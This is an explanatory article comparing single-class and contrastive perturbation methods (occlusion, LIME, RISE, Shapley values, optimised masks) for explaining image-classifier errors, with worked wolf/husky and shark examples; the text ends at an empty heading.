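# Explaining Classifier Errors by Perturbation: Single-Class and Contrastive Methods Compared

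## Classifier scores, perturbations and the questions an explanation answers

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed list of classes. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which hold millions of numbers learned in training. Nobody can tell from those numbers why a network made a particular decision, so researchers have developed methods that explain one decision at a time. Many of these methods work by perturbation. They remove or alter part of the input, run the classifier again and record how the output changes. If the score for "wolf" drops sharply when a grey square covers the animal's ears, the ears mattered to that score.

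People want such explanations most when a model surprises them. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 design practitioners who worked on AI products at IBM. Questions about individual predictions came up for every product, typically after an unexpected output. Errors are awkward to explain because they involve at least two classes, the one the model chose and the one it should have chosen, while the best-known perturbation methods track the score of only one. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

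### From an image to class scores

The final layer of a classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. A logit can be positive or negative and has no natural unit, so a logit of 3 means little without the other classes' logits for comparison.

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, an early paper on explaining image networks, write *S* for a class's logit and *P* for its probability:

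$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over all classes makes the results add up to 1. Suppose a photograph of a husky goes into a classifier that has just three classes:

| Class | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.60 |
| Husky | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.37 |
| Tabby cat | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

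The exponentials sum to 33.27, so the probability of wolf is 20.09 divided by 33.27, or 0.60. The model labels the husky a wolf, but the wolf logit is only 0.5 higher than the husky logit.

Such close scores occur in practice. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave Google's Inception network a picture containing an acoustic guitar. Its top three classes were electric guitar at 0.32, acoustic guitar at 0.24 and Labrador at 0.21. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), a more recent network gave one photograph 0.47 for ice cream and 0.44 for chocolate sauce. Both were in the scene, so this was a minor mistake at most.

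A change to the input can alter a class's probability without altering its logit. Suppose an edit to the husky photograph lowers the husky logit from 2.5 to 1.0 and leaves the other two logits alone. The wolf logit is still 3.0, but the wolf probability rises from 0.60 to 0.84, because softmax divides by a total that includes every class. Simonyan and colleagues had to deal with this effect when they generated images to show what a network had learned about a class. Lowering the other classes' logits can be enough to give one class a high probability, so they maximised that class's logit instead. They also tried maximising the probability, but the images were less distinct.

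### Saliency maps, perturbations and gradients

A saliency map colours the input to show how important each part was. The parts may be single pixels, square patches or superpixels, which are groups of adjacent, similar pixels that a method treats as one unit. Importance is always relative to a particular number that the model computed, such as the score for one class. The same photograph therefore has one map for the wolf score and another for the husky score, and the two may differ.

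Gradient methods are one of the two main ways to get importance scores. They use the network's internal parameters to calculate how fast a class's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The best-known related method is *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). It takes the gradient of one class's logit at the last convolutional layer, which is the last stage that preserves information about location in the image, and uses it to build a coarse heatmap of the regions that raise that logit.

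Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the model's output changes. Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe the guiding question as which parts of the input would most change the prediction if they were hidden from the model. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covers one part of the image at a time. LIME greys out many random combinations of superpixels and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores.

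The practical trade-off is between access to the model and computing time. As Abhishek and Kamath (2022) explain in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, a gradient method needs the model's parameters but can score every pixel in one or a few passes through the network. A perturbation method only needs to run the model, so it works on systems whose internals are secret, but it has to run the model many times. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one Inception prediction. Abhishek and Kamath mention a more elaborate perturbation method that averaged 70 minutes per explanation on VGG-16, another image network of that period, even with a graphics processor.

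The two families also measure different things. A gradient describes the response to a minute change, while a perturbation records the response to a change large enough to see, and a neural network may react to the two in unrelated ways. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. They treated occlusion as the reference for faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what the model computes rather than what looks plausible to a person. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 means that both maps put the regions in the same order and 0 means no relation. This is a weak correlation, though higher than those of three rival methods, which scored between 0.168 and 0.220. Occlusion is also an imperfect reference, because, as Abhishek and Kamath caution, a perturbation result holds only for the exact pixels changed and the exact way of changing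 them. For example, a model may respond differently to an animal with a grey square over its ears than to an animal without ears.

Perturbation and gradient methods can each explain either a single class's score or the gap between two classes. *What Pixels Are Enough?* ran its mask-finding procedure twice on the dessert photograph with identical settings, once for the probability of ice cream and once for the probability of chocolate sauce, and the two runs picked out visibly different regions. So when a contrastive method that uses gradients gives a different map from a single-class method that uses occlusion, the competing class is only one possible reason, and the use of gradients instead of occlusion is another.

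### Three questions about a husky labelled a wolf

In the standard example of a misleading classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow mislabelled as a wolf. Before seeing any explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as something the model might be using. After seeing LIME's maps, 25 did, and the number who trusted the model fell from ten to three.

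That model had only two classes, so anything that raised the probability of wolf lowered the probability of husky by the same amount, and an explanation of one probability also explained the other. Most classifiers have many more classes, so a person looking at the mislabelled husky can ask several different questions.

One question is "why wolf?" A useful answer would identify everything in the photograph that raised the wolf score: the pointed ears, grey fur, long muzzle and snow. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2021) define a "why" question as one about the reason for a specific prediction, and they match it with methods that score the importance of each feature. The earlier study by Liao and colleagues likewise lists saliency maps as a way to answer only "why" questions.

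"Why wolf rather than husky?" calls for a shorter answer. Huskies also have pointed ears and grey fur, so if those features helped both classes equally, the answer can leave them out. A good answer would give the features that favoured wolf, perhaps the snow, and any that favoured husky but not by enough, such as a collar. Husky is the competing class here, which philosophers call the foil, and the answer depends on it. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, give the example of a map that highlights fur texture. It might help explain why a model chose husky over shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why it chose dog over cat.

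Someone might also ask what change would make the model predict "husky". The answer is an edit that flips the label, such as replacing the snow with grass. Several edits may work, and some may have little to do with the original mistake. Adding a second collar might flip the label, for example, but nobody would say the lack of one caused the error. One practitioner whom Liao and colleagues interviewed wanted this kind of answer from LIME. LIME could attribute a forecast that a garment would not sell to its boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have made a difference.

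Du and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with a rejected mortgage application. The applicant might ask why a neighbour got a loan and they didn't, which calls for a comparison, for instance that the neighbour earns more and has a stronger credit history. If they ask how to get approved instead, they need a target, such as the income that would be enough.

Method names are a poor guide to the question each method answers. Liao and Varshney note that people sometimes use "contrastive" for explanations found by searching for a change that would alter the prediction. Abhishek and Kamath's review uses the term both for methods that search for an altered input and for one that passes the contrast between two classes back through the network to draw a heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues use "counterfactual explanation" for a Grad-CAM map made with the gradient's sign reversed, which marks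 regions whose removal should make the model more confident in a class. For studying errors, "contrastive" is more useful in its narrow sense, for an explanation of why the model gave one class rather than another named class.

### Shared and discriminating evidence

The questions "why wolf?" and "why wolf rather than husky?" differ because an input can contain two kinds of evidence. Shared evidence raises the scores of the predicted class and the competing class equally, so it does not affect which one scores higher. Discriminating evidence increases or decreases the difference between the two scores.

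In the three-class example, suppose the grey fur contributes 2 to both the wolf and husky logits. Covering it leaves wolf at 1.0 and husky at 0.5, so the model still predicts "wolf" by the same half-logit margin. Suppose also that the snow contributes 1.5 to the wolf logit and nothing to the husky logit. Covering only the snow leaves wolf at 1.5 and husky at 2.5, and the label changes. The snow is therefore discriminating evidence, even though the fur, which is shared evidence, contributes more to the wolf logit.

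In real images, a patch's contribution is rarely purely shared or purely discriminating. A patch might add 3 to one class's logit and 2 to the other's, so most of its effect is shared and the remaining 1 favours the first class. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, found this sort of mixture in a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They extracted recurring visual patterns, or concepts, from the network's internal activity and used gradients, rather than covering up pixels, to work out how much each concept contributed to each class's logit.

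Their main example was the beagle and the English foxhound, two similar hounds that the network often confuses. Several of the concepts that mattered most to the beagle logit also raised the foxhound logit, so the two effects partly cancelled. The researchers interpret these as generic hound-like or dog-like features. One concept from the beagle set favoured the foxhound on balance. When they compared the beagle with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with it less often, more of the same concepts raised the beagle logit but barely raised, or even lowered, the ridgeback logit. Whether a feature counts as shared therefore depends on the competing class as well as the image.

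### What the two sides disagree about

A single-class explanation scores parts of the input by their effect on the output for one class, usually the predicted class. It answers a question such as "why wolf?" Someone investigating an error usually wants to know "why wolf rather than husky?", and critics say that answering one question does not answer the other. Visser and colleagues name misclassification as a case where the comparative question is more natural. Elisha and colleagues complain that most saliency methods do not support it.

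Some practitioners have noticed the gap too. Several of the people Liao and colleagues interviewed worked on text classifiers and found that highlighting the keywords behind a prediction was inadequate. One said such an explanation "wouldn't be able to explain that error". The interviews are evidence that practitioners perceive a need, but they are a weak measure of it, since all 20 interviewees worked for the same company and most were reporting what their users wanted.

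People who use single-class maps can still consider the other class by mapping it separately. To study VGG-16's mistakes, Selvaraju and colleagues made one map for the predicted class and another for the correct class. They concluded that some seemingly unreasonable predictions had reasonable explanations, and that some errors came from ambiguities in ImageNet's labels. Ribeiro and colleagues made a separate map for each of the top three classes for their guitar picture. From the electric-guitar map, they concluded that the network had mistaken the acoustic guitar for an electric one because of the fretboard. But acoustic guitars have fretboards too, so a critic would want to know how much the fretboard added to the score for "acoustic guitar".

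## How to build a perturbation map for one class

A single-class map gives each part of the input an importance score, calculated by running the classifier many times with different parts hidden. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 published methods fit this pattern. Three choices define each method: how to remove a part, which model output to measure, and how to summarise the results.

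The choices are independent, so two methods with different names may differ in only one of them. For example, occlusion, LIME and a random-masking method called RISE all fill the hidden parts of an image with a fixed colour and record the score of one class, and they differ only in how they summarise the scores.

The summary matters because it condenses the scores for many different sets of visible parts. Here *D* is the set of all parts, and *u*(*S*) is the chosen class's score when only the parts in the set *S* are visible. An image with *d* parts has 2<sup>*d*</sup> such sets, or over a million for 20 superpixels. Most methods therefore try only a sample of the sets, and occlusion tries very few.

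### Covering one part at a time

Occlusion starts with the class's score on the intact image. It then covers one part, runs the classifier again and takes the difference:

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$$

Here $D \setminus \{i\}$ means every part except part *i*. The method runs the classifier once for each part and once for the intact image. If the part is a square that slides across the image in small steps, several squares will cover the same pixel, and the pixel's importance is the average of the differences for those squares.

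Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, plotted the probability of the correct class at each position of a grey square, without the subtraction, so low values marked the important places. When the classifier makes an error, the correct class is not the predicted class. In their photograph of a pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. In a photograph of a car, the strongest pattern detector in one of the network's late layers responded to text on the bodywork, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel.

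Covering part of an image with a grey square is a crude way to remove it, because the square becomes part of the image. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) introduces prediction difference analysis, which simulates not knowing what a patch contains. For a 10-by-10-pixel patch, a statistical model of image patches generates ten plausible fillings that agree with the surrounding border of pixels. The method runs the classifier on all ten versions and uses the average probability as an estimate of the probability with the patch unknown.

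To compare the two probabilities, the researchers used the odds of the class, which are *p* / (1 − *p*). The patch's score is called its weight of evidence:

$$WE = \log_2 \text{odds}(c \mid \text{image}) - \log_2 \text{odds}(c \mid \text{image without the patch})$$

If hiding a patch lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.5, the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1 and the patch scores 2. A negative score means the class became more probable when the patch was hidden, so the patch was evidence against the class. The window then moves on, and each pixel gets the average score of all the windows that contained it. A 224-by-224 image has more than 46,000 window positions, so filling the window ten times at each position requires over 460,000 runs of the classifier. This method took 70 minutes to explain one VGG-16 prediction.

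With realistic fillings, a patch scores highly only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its surroundings. Zintgraf and colleagues found that this method produced maps concentrated more tightly on the object than pasting in patches from the same place in other images, which they count as an improvement. However, it could mislead someone investigating a husky in the snow. If snow surrounds the gap, the model of image patches will probably fill it with more snow, and the map will show little effect.

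### When either of two parts is enough

Occlusion has a more basic weakness. Suppose a photograph has two segments, left and right, and both contain snow. The model gives "wolf" a probability of 0.8 if at least one patch of snow is visible, and 0.1 if neither is.

| Left segment | Right segment | Probability of wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.8 |
| Visible | Hidden | 0.8 |
| Hidden | Visible | 0.8 |
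| Hidden | Hidden | 0.1 |

When occlusion hides either snow segment, the probability of "wolf" stays at 0.8 because the other segment is still visible. Both segments therefore score 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and the map is blank, even though the probability would be very low with both hidden. Occlusion never tests that case, which is the bottom row of the table. More generally, Covert and colleagues point out that removing parts individually can give near-zero scores to a group of related features that matter a great deal together.

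LIME does try such combinations. For an image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into *d* superpixels.
2. Draw random masks. Each is a list of *d* ones and zeros, where 1 keeps a superpixel and 0 replaces it with grey or with its own average colour. About 1,000 masks is typical.
3. Run the classifier on each altered image and record the chosen class's probability.
4. Give each altered image a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, so that images with little hidden count most.
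5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the ones and zeros. Its coefficients are the importance scores.

The last step is a weighted least-squares regression. Writing *z* for a mask, *f*(*z*) for the recorded probability and π(*z*) for the weight, it chooses the numbers *b* that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\Big(f(z) - b_0 - \sum_{i} b_i z_i\Big)^2$$

Ribeiro and colleagues also capped the number of superpixels in an explanation, at ten for the guitar picture, to keep it readable.

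If the four rows of the snow table have equal weight and there is no cap, each coefficient is the average probability with the segment visible minus the average with it hidden, because every combination appears once. For the left segment, these averages are 0.8 and (0.8 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.45, so its score is 0.35. The right segment gets the same score.

The score of 0.35 depends on weighting the rows equally. LIME normally gives distant samples less weight, and the row with both segments hidden is the most distant. If the original has a weight of 1, the rows with one segment hidden 0.5, and the row with both hidden 0.1, each score falls to 0.14. If the row with both hidden has zero weight, the scores are zero, as in occlusion. Covert and colleagues proved that, in general, occlusion is LIME's regression without any penalty on the coefficients, restricted to samples with at most one part hidden.

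Ribeiro and colleagues compared explanation methods on product reviews. They trained classifiers that used at most ten words in any one review, so they knew which words mattered, and checked how many of those words each method found. A method that removed one word at a time did badly on decision trees, where changing a single word often doesn't change the prediction. LIME found more than 90 percent of the words.

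But LIME's scores don't show whether one patch of snow is enough or both are necessary. If the model instead needed to see both patches, and gave "wolf" 0.1 when either was missing, the averages would be 0.45 and 0.1, and the regression would again give each segment 0.35. Occlusion would give each segment 0.7, compared with 0 in the original example, so it separates the two cases but misses the snow's effect when one patch is enough. A straight-line model can't represent "either" or "both", and in the original example its predictions miss all four probabilities by 0.175.

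### Averaging over random masks and orderings

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced, does without superpixels and regression. It makes *N* random masks, runs the classifier on each masked image, and averages the masks, counting each in proportion to the score it produced. For a pixel λ:

$$\text{importance}(\lambda) \approx \frac{s_1 M_1(\lambda) + s_2 M_2(\lambda) + \dots + s_N M_N(\lambda)}{qN}$$

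Here $s_1$ is the class's score under the first mask, $M_1(\lambda)$ is how visible that mask leaves the pixel, from 0 to 1, and *q* is the average proportion of the image that a mask leaves visible. The result estimates the class's average score when that pixel is visible. To make each mask, RISE draws a small grid of ones and zeros, enlarges it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and crops it at a random offset. It does this because switching pixels on and off individually would produce a kind of noise that can distort the network's scores.

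In the snow example, RISE gives each segment 0.8, the probability whenever that segment is visible. This score isn't directly comparable to LIME's 0.35, because RISE doesn't subtract the average probability for masks that hide the segment. A third segment that made no difference to the model would still get 0.625, so only the differences between scores within a RISE map carry information.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. The parts of the image start hidden and appear one at a time, in some order, and each part gets credit for the change in score when it appears. Its Shapley value is the average credit over every possible order:

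$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big(u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big)$$

In the snow example, whichever segment appears first raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.8, and the second adds nothing. Each segment comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.35. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the probability with the whole image visible and the probability with none of it visible, which here is 0.7.

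Equal-weight LIME and the Shapley value agree for two segments but differ for three interchangeable patches of snow. Each patch has a Shapley value of 0.7 / 3, or 0.233, while the equal-weight regression gives it 0.175, so the three regression scores add up to 0.525 instead of 0.7. Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete of these summaries, partly because it accounts for the whole score, but they accept that the best choice may depend on the use.

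The number of orders grows even faster than the number of masks, so in practice programs sample them. Lundberg and Lee found a shortcut, which they described in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that gave the SHAP method its name. LIME's regression returns Shapley values if the weight of a mask that leaves |*S*| parts visible is

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

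KernelSHAP's weights are largest for masks that hide almost everything or almost nothing, whereas LIME's keep falling as more of the image is hidden. KernelSHAP's formula gives infinite weight to the intact image and the fully hidden one. In *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), Covert and Lee write this as a constraint that the scores must add up to the difference between the model's outputs for those two images. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), Lundberg and Lee reported that the two sets of weights produce quite different scores when a model is far from linear.

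Sampling adds its own error. *Shapley Values* (2025) confirmed that the error of the regression shortcut shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. It also resolved an open question by finding that the estimates are slightly biased.

### Searching for the smallest mask that matters

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, replaced random masks with a search for one good mask. Their mask *m* gives every pixel a number between 0 (fully removed) and 1 (untouched). In what they call the deletion game, the program looks for the smallest removal that makes the class's score collapse:

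$$m^* = \arg\min_{m}\; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

The first term grows with the amount removed, and λ sets its weight. The second term is the score of class *c* after the mask alters the image *x*<sub>0</sub>. In the matching preservation game, the goal is to find the smallest region that keeps the score high by itself.

The two games produce different results in the snow example. If the penalty on removal is small enough, the deletion game removes both segments, because removing only one does not lower the class score. The preservation game keeps only one segment, chosen arbitrarily. If it keeps the left one, someone who saw only that result might conclude that the snow on the right was irrelevant.

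| Method | Left segment | Right segment |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 |
| LIME with equal weights | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| RISE | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Deletion mask | Removed | Removed |
| Preservation mask | One of the two kept | One of the two kept |

The search follows the gradient of the score for about 300 steps, so unlike the other methods it needs access to the network's internals. A neural network can react strongly to small, odd patterns, and a search that is free to choose any mask will find masks that create such patterns instead of hiding the evidence for the class. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask contained swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it put sharp marks in the sky instead of deleting a pole. Fong and Vedaldi made such masks less likely by building the mask from a coarse 28-by-28 grid, penalising abrupt changes and shifting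 the image slightly at random during the search.

### What goes in the gap

All these methods have to replace the hidden part with something, and the replacement also affects the model's output. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may label a balloon because of its outline, whatever the oval contains.

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, give an example from satellite and aerial images. Their model assigned one image a probability of 0.90 for "agricultural land". When they covered part of the farmland with a black rectangle, the probability rose to 0.99. Occlusion would therefore give that patch of farmland a score of −0.09, treating it as evidence against "agricultural land". With most of the image black, the model still gave the class a probability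 of 0.38.

The researchers offer two reasons. First, the training images contain no black rectangles, and networks are unreliable on inputs unlike their training data. Second, farmland covers so much of the image that one rectangle leaves plenty visible, as with the snow in the two-segment example. The second reason explains why the probability didn't fall, but only the first could explain why it rose. The researchers expect LIME to have similar trouble with such images, because hiding a few superpixels barely changes the prediction and the regression spreads importance almost evenly.

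A rise in the score is ambiguous. When Fong and Vedaldi altered a box around a truck's back bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. The bumper may have supported another class, or the altered box may have looked more like part of a truck than the bumper did. Repeating the test with a different filling would help tell these apart, since an effect of the bumper itself should persist.

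Blurring avoids hard edges, but Covert and colleagues point out that it leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains recognisable. Average colours can also leave objects recognisable. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight simple colour replacements in LIME on a picture of a band-aid, including black and several kinds of average. The band-aid was not the most important superpixel in any of the resulting maps. A colour close to the original hides very little, and a superpixel's outline can reveal what was inside it.

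Their alternative, LILI, keeps the rest of LIME but fills the gaps using LaMa, an image-generation network trained to complete missing regions (a task called inpainting). At first, when the fruit was masked out of a picture of rose hips, LaMa used a few leftover pixels at the edges to paint it back in. Lindl and colleagues solved this by widening each mask by a few pixels. On the band-aid picture, LILI did pick out the band-aid.

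They compared LILI with ordinary LIME and with LIME-G, a version that uses an older inpainting network:

| Measure | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real photographs (lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Mean saliency metric, best setting (lower is better) | −1.63 | −1.74 | −1.82 |
| Agreement between repeated runs (1 is perfect) | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | 8.7–9.2 | 12.1–12.6 |

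LILI's altered images are clearly more realistic than LIME's, but the evidence that its maps are better is weaker. The saliency metric crops the image to the region that the map highlights and gives a better score to a small crop that the classifier still recognises. LILI leads LIME by 0.19 on 100 images, while the scores for the middle half of the images span more than one point for either method. LILI also takes almost three times as long and is slightly less repeatable, probably because what LaMa paints in one gap depends on which other gaps it has to fill.

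Covert and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer realistic fillings. If the model's outputs are to behave like proper probabilities when part of the image is unknown, they should be averages over everything that could plausibly be there, given the rest. A fixed grey meets that standard only if the hidden region is always grey. But a plausible filling can itself affect the scores. If an inpainting network replaces snow with grass, the wolf's score may fall because the snow is gone, and the husky's score may also rise because of the grass.

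### What the methods record about other classes

Abhishek and Kamath put contrastive methods in a separate category from perturbation methods. The original perturbation papers discussed competing classes more than that division suggests.

Zeiler and Fergus drew a second map alongside the one for the correct class, showing the most probable label at each position of the grey square. For most positions in the dog photograph, the label was "pomeranian", but when the square covered the dog's face and not the ball, it was "tennis ball". The first map shows only that the face mattered to "pomeranian", while the second also shows which class replaced it. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) describes both kinds of map and includes an Afghan hound that a network confused with an ice lolly, which a map of the correct class alone could not have revealed.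 A label map changes only when the most probable class changes, so it doesn't show when another class comes close.

Ribeiro and colleagues state in a footnote that LIME explains each class separately, which is why they have three guitar maps. Petsiuk and colleagues did much the same with RISE. In one of their photographs, of several sheep, the network also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, and the researchers suggest that black sheep may have been rare in the training data. In a picture of two birds, the network gave "bird" 100 percent and "person" 39 percent, and most of the evidence for the person came from the bird on the left. Those scores add up to more than 100 percent, so they can't have come from a single softmax over the classes. Because the network could report a bird and a person together, the question was why it detected a person at all, and a single-class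 map can address that.

Zintgraf and colleagues came closest to a comparison between classes. They mapped the top three classes for several images twice, once using the logits and once using the softmax probabilities. For a picture of elephants, the top three classes were all kinds of elephant, and their logit maps looked alike because the same features identify any elephant. The probability maps looked different, and the ears stood out as the feature that decided between the three. The researchers attributed the difference to softmax, which ties each class's probability to the other classes' scores. They judged the maps by eye, on images they had picked to show a range of behaviour, so the example doesn't show how common the effect is.

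A probability map also doesn't show which competing class a region supports. In another example, the network correctly recognised a cockatoo, but parts of the bird's body counted against "cockatoo". Zintgraf and colleagues thought the network had most likely taken them as evidence for "white wolf", its second choice. They had to infer this because the 1 − *p* in the odds combines the probabilities of all the other classes, so weight of evidence can't separate one competitor from the rest.

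The methods ignore alternative classes mainly because of how people use them. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, write the formulas for occlusion and RISE with the class as a subscript, and the user can fill in any class. Covert and colleagues note more generally that removal can explain virtually any number a model computes. Some of the methods they cover measure the model's error against the true label, so the explanation involves the true class even when the model predicts another. But they also observe that methods for models with many classes often track a single output, the class of interest. Lindl and colleagues, for example, explained only the top class of each image in their tests.

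For most of these methods, mapping a second class takes almost no extra computation. Each run of the classifier produces scores for every class, so the runs used to build an occlusion, LIME, RISE or Shapley map for "wolf" can also be used to build one for "husky". Optimised masks are the exception because the search depends on the class from the first step, so a mask for "husky" needs a new search.

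## When an error needs a competing class, and which one to choose

Most perturbation methods can score a second class at almost no extra cost, but that doesn't settle whether an explanation of an error has to include one. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. When a classifier makes an error, it prefers a wrong class to the right one.
2. A map for the predicted class can consist of shared evidence, which supports both classes equally.
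3. Shared evidence cannot account for a preference between the two classes.

A map for the predicted class can therefore fail to explain an error. Defenders of single-class maps can accept this and still argue that such failures are rare.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea that explanations involve comparisons comes from philosophy. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2017) retells an example that Bas van Fraassen discussed in 1980, the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Someone might want to know why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, or why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit. "Because he was hungry" could answer the first question but not the second, since other fruit would have fed him just as well.

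Peter Lipton developed the idea in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). He called the event that happened the fact (P) and the alternative the foil (Q). Under his "Difference Condition", which Lavelle, Botterill and Lock quote in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (2012), a good answer to "why P rather than Q?" names something that helped to cause P and had no counterpart in the events that led to Q not happening. Suppose Neil and Mary eat the same meal and only Neil gets food poisoning. The meal may have caused his illness, but it can't explain why he fell ill rather than Mary, because she ate it too.

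*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) brought this work to AI researchers. It surveyed the social sciences and concluded that people ask only for contrastive explanations, though they often leave the foil unspoken. *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) gives an everyday example of shared evidence. "Because he was hot" doesn't help someone who wants to know why Mr Jones opened the window instead of turning on the air conditioner, since being hot was a reason to do either.

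Classifiers don't fit Lipton's condition exactly. The condition compares two histories, such as Neil's and Mary's, whereas the wolf and husky scores come from the same photograph, so the snow can't be present in one history and missing from the other. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton accepted that his model works smoothly only when there are two actual instances to compare. He had trouble, for example, with the question of why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell.

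David Lewis's rival account is easier to apply. Lewis said that the explanation should cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. An invitation from Monash University explained why he went there rather than to Oxford. His wish to visit good friends did not explain it, because he had good friends in both places. Lipton objected that the Monash invitation would still pass this test if Oxford had invited him too. Similarly, snow in a photograph can pass the test as an explanation of why a classifier chose "wolf" rather than "husky", even if a collar favours "husky" by the same amount.

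### Do the premises hold?

The predicted class is the one with the highest logit, so in an error it always outscores the right class, unless the right class isn't on the model's list and so has no logit. The predicted class also outscores every other wrong class, so the comparison with the right class is only one of many that could be made.

Rudin (2018) illustrates the second premise in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* with a photograph of a Siberian husky and two saliency maps, one for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The two maps are nearly identical. Someone who saw only the husky map might well find it convincing, which is why Rudin considers it misleading to demonstrate a method on the correct class alone.

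Similar maps don't prove that the evidence is shared, however. Programs commonly rescale each map before displaying it, which *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) describes as standard for Grad-CAM and related methods. If the husky's face added 8 to the husky logit and only 0.1 to the flute logit, it could look equally bright in both maps. A map also shows only the location of the evidence. A shark's head might support one species because of its width and another because of its blunt snout, and both maps would highlight the head.

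Rudin's example is also a single picture, but Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, looked at hundreds of photographs. They made Grad-CAM maps for each network's top two classes and measured how much the most important 5 percent of pixels overlapped. The median overlap was significantly below half on only one of the four networks. Overlapping maps are therefore common, at least for Grad-CAM, although this test can't distinguish shared evidence from different evidence in the same place.

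The third premise follows from arithmetic, as the example of the husky's grey fur showed. But evidence that two classes share may still favour both of them over a third. The effect of one part of an image can also depend on which other parts are visible. Suppose snow counts as evidence for "wolf" only when the network also detects fur. Covering the fur would then also remove the snow's effect, so the fur would help decide between wolf and husky even if it added equally to both logits when there was no snow.

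### A tiger shark labelled a hammerhead

Consider a made-up example in which a classifier labels a photograph of a tiger shark "hammerhead". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each part of the photograph adds a fixed amount to each logit:

| Part of the photograph | Hammerhead | Tiger shark | Great white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body and fins | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Open water | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
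| Head | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Stripes on the flank | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Logit | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

The map for "hammerhead" follows the first column of numbers. The body and fins are brightest, the head is half as bright, the water is fainter still and the stripes are blank. The user can at least see from this that the model responded mainly to the shark, not to a boat or a caption in the corner of the picture.

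But the map is misleading about what decided the label. Covering the body and fins lowers all three logits by 3, so the model still predicts "hammerhead". Covering the head leaves hammerhead at 4.0 and tiger shark at 4.8, which corrects the error. The map also leaves out the stripes, which were the best evidence for the right answer. A user who saw that the model gave the stripes too little weight might look for more training photographs that show them clearly.

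Lipton makes a similar point about a car belching black smoke. Many causes of the smoke also cause the car to run normally, so a mechanic who removed one might only stop the engine. A more useful question is why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

### Three replies

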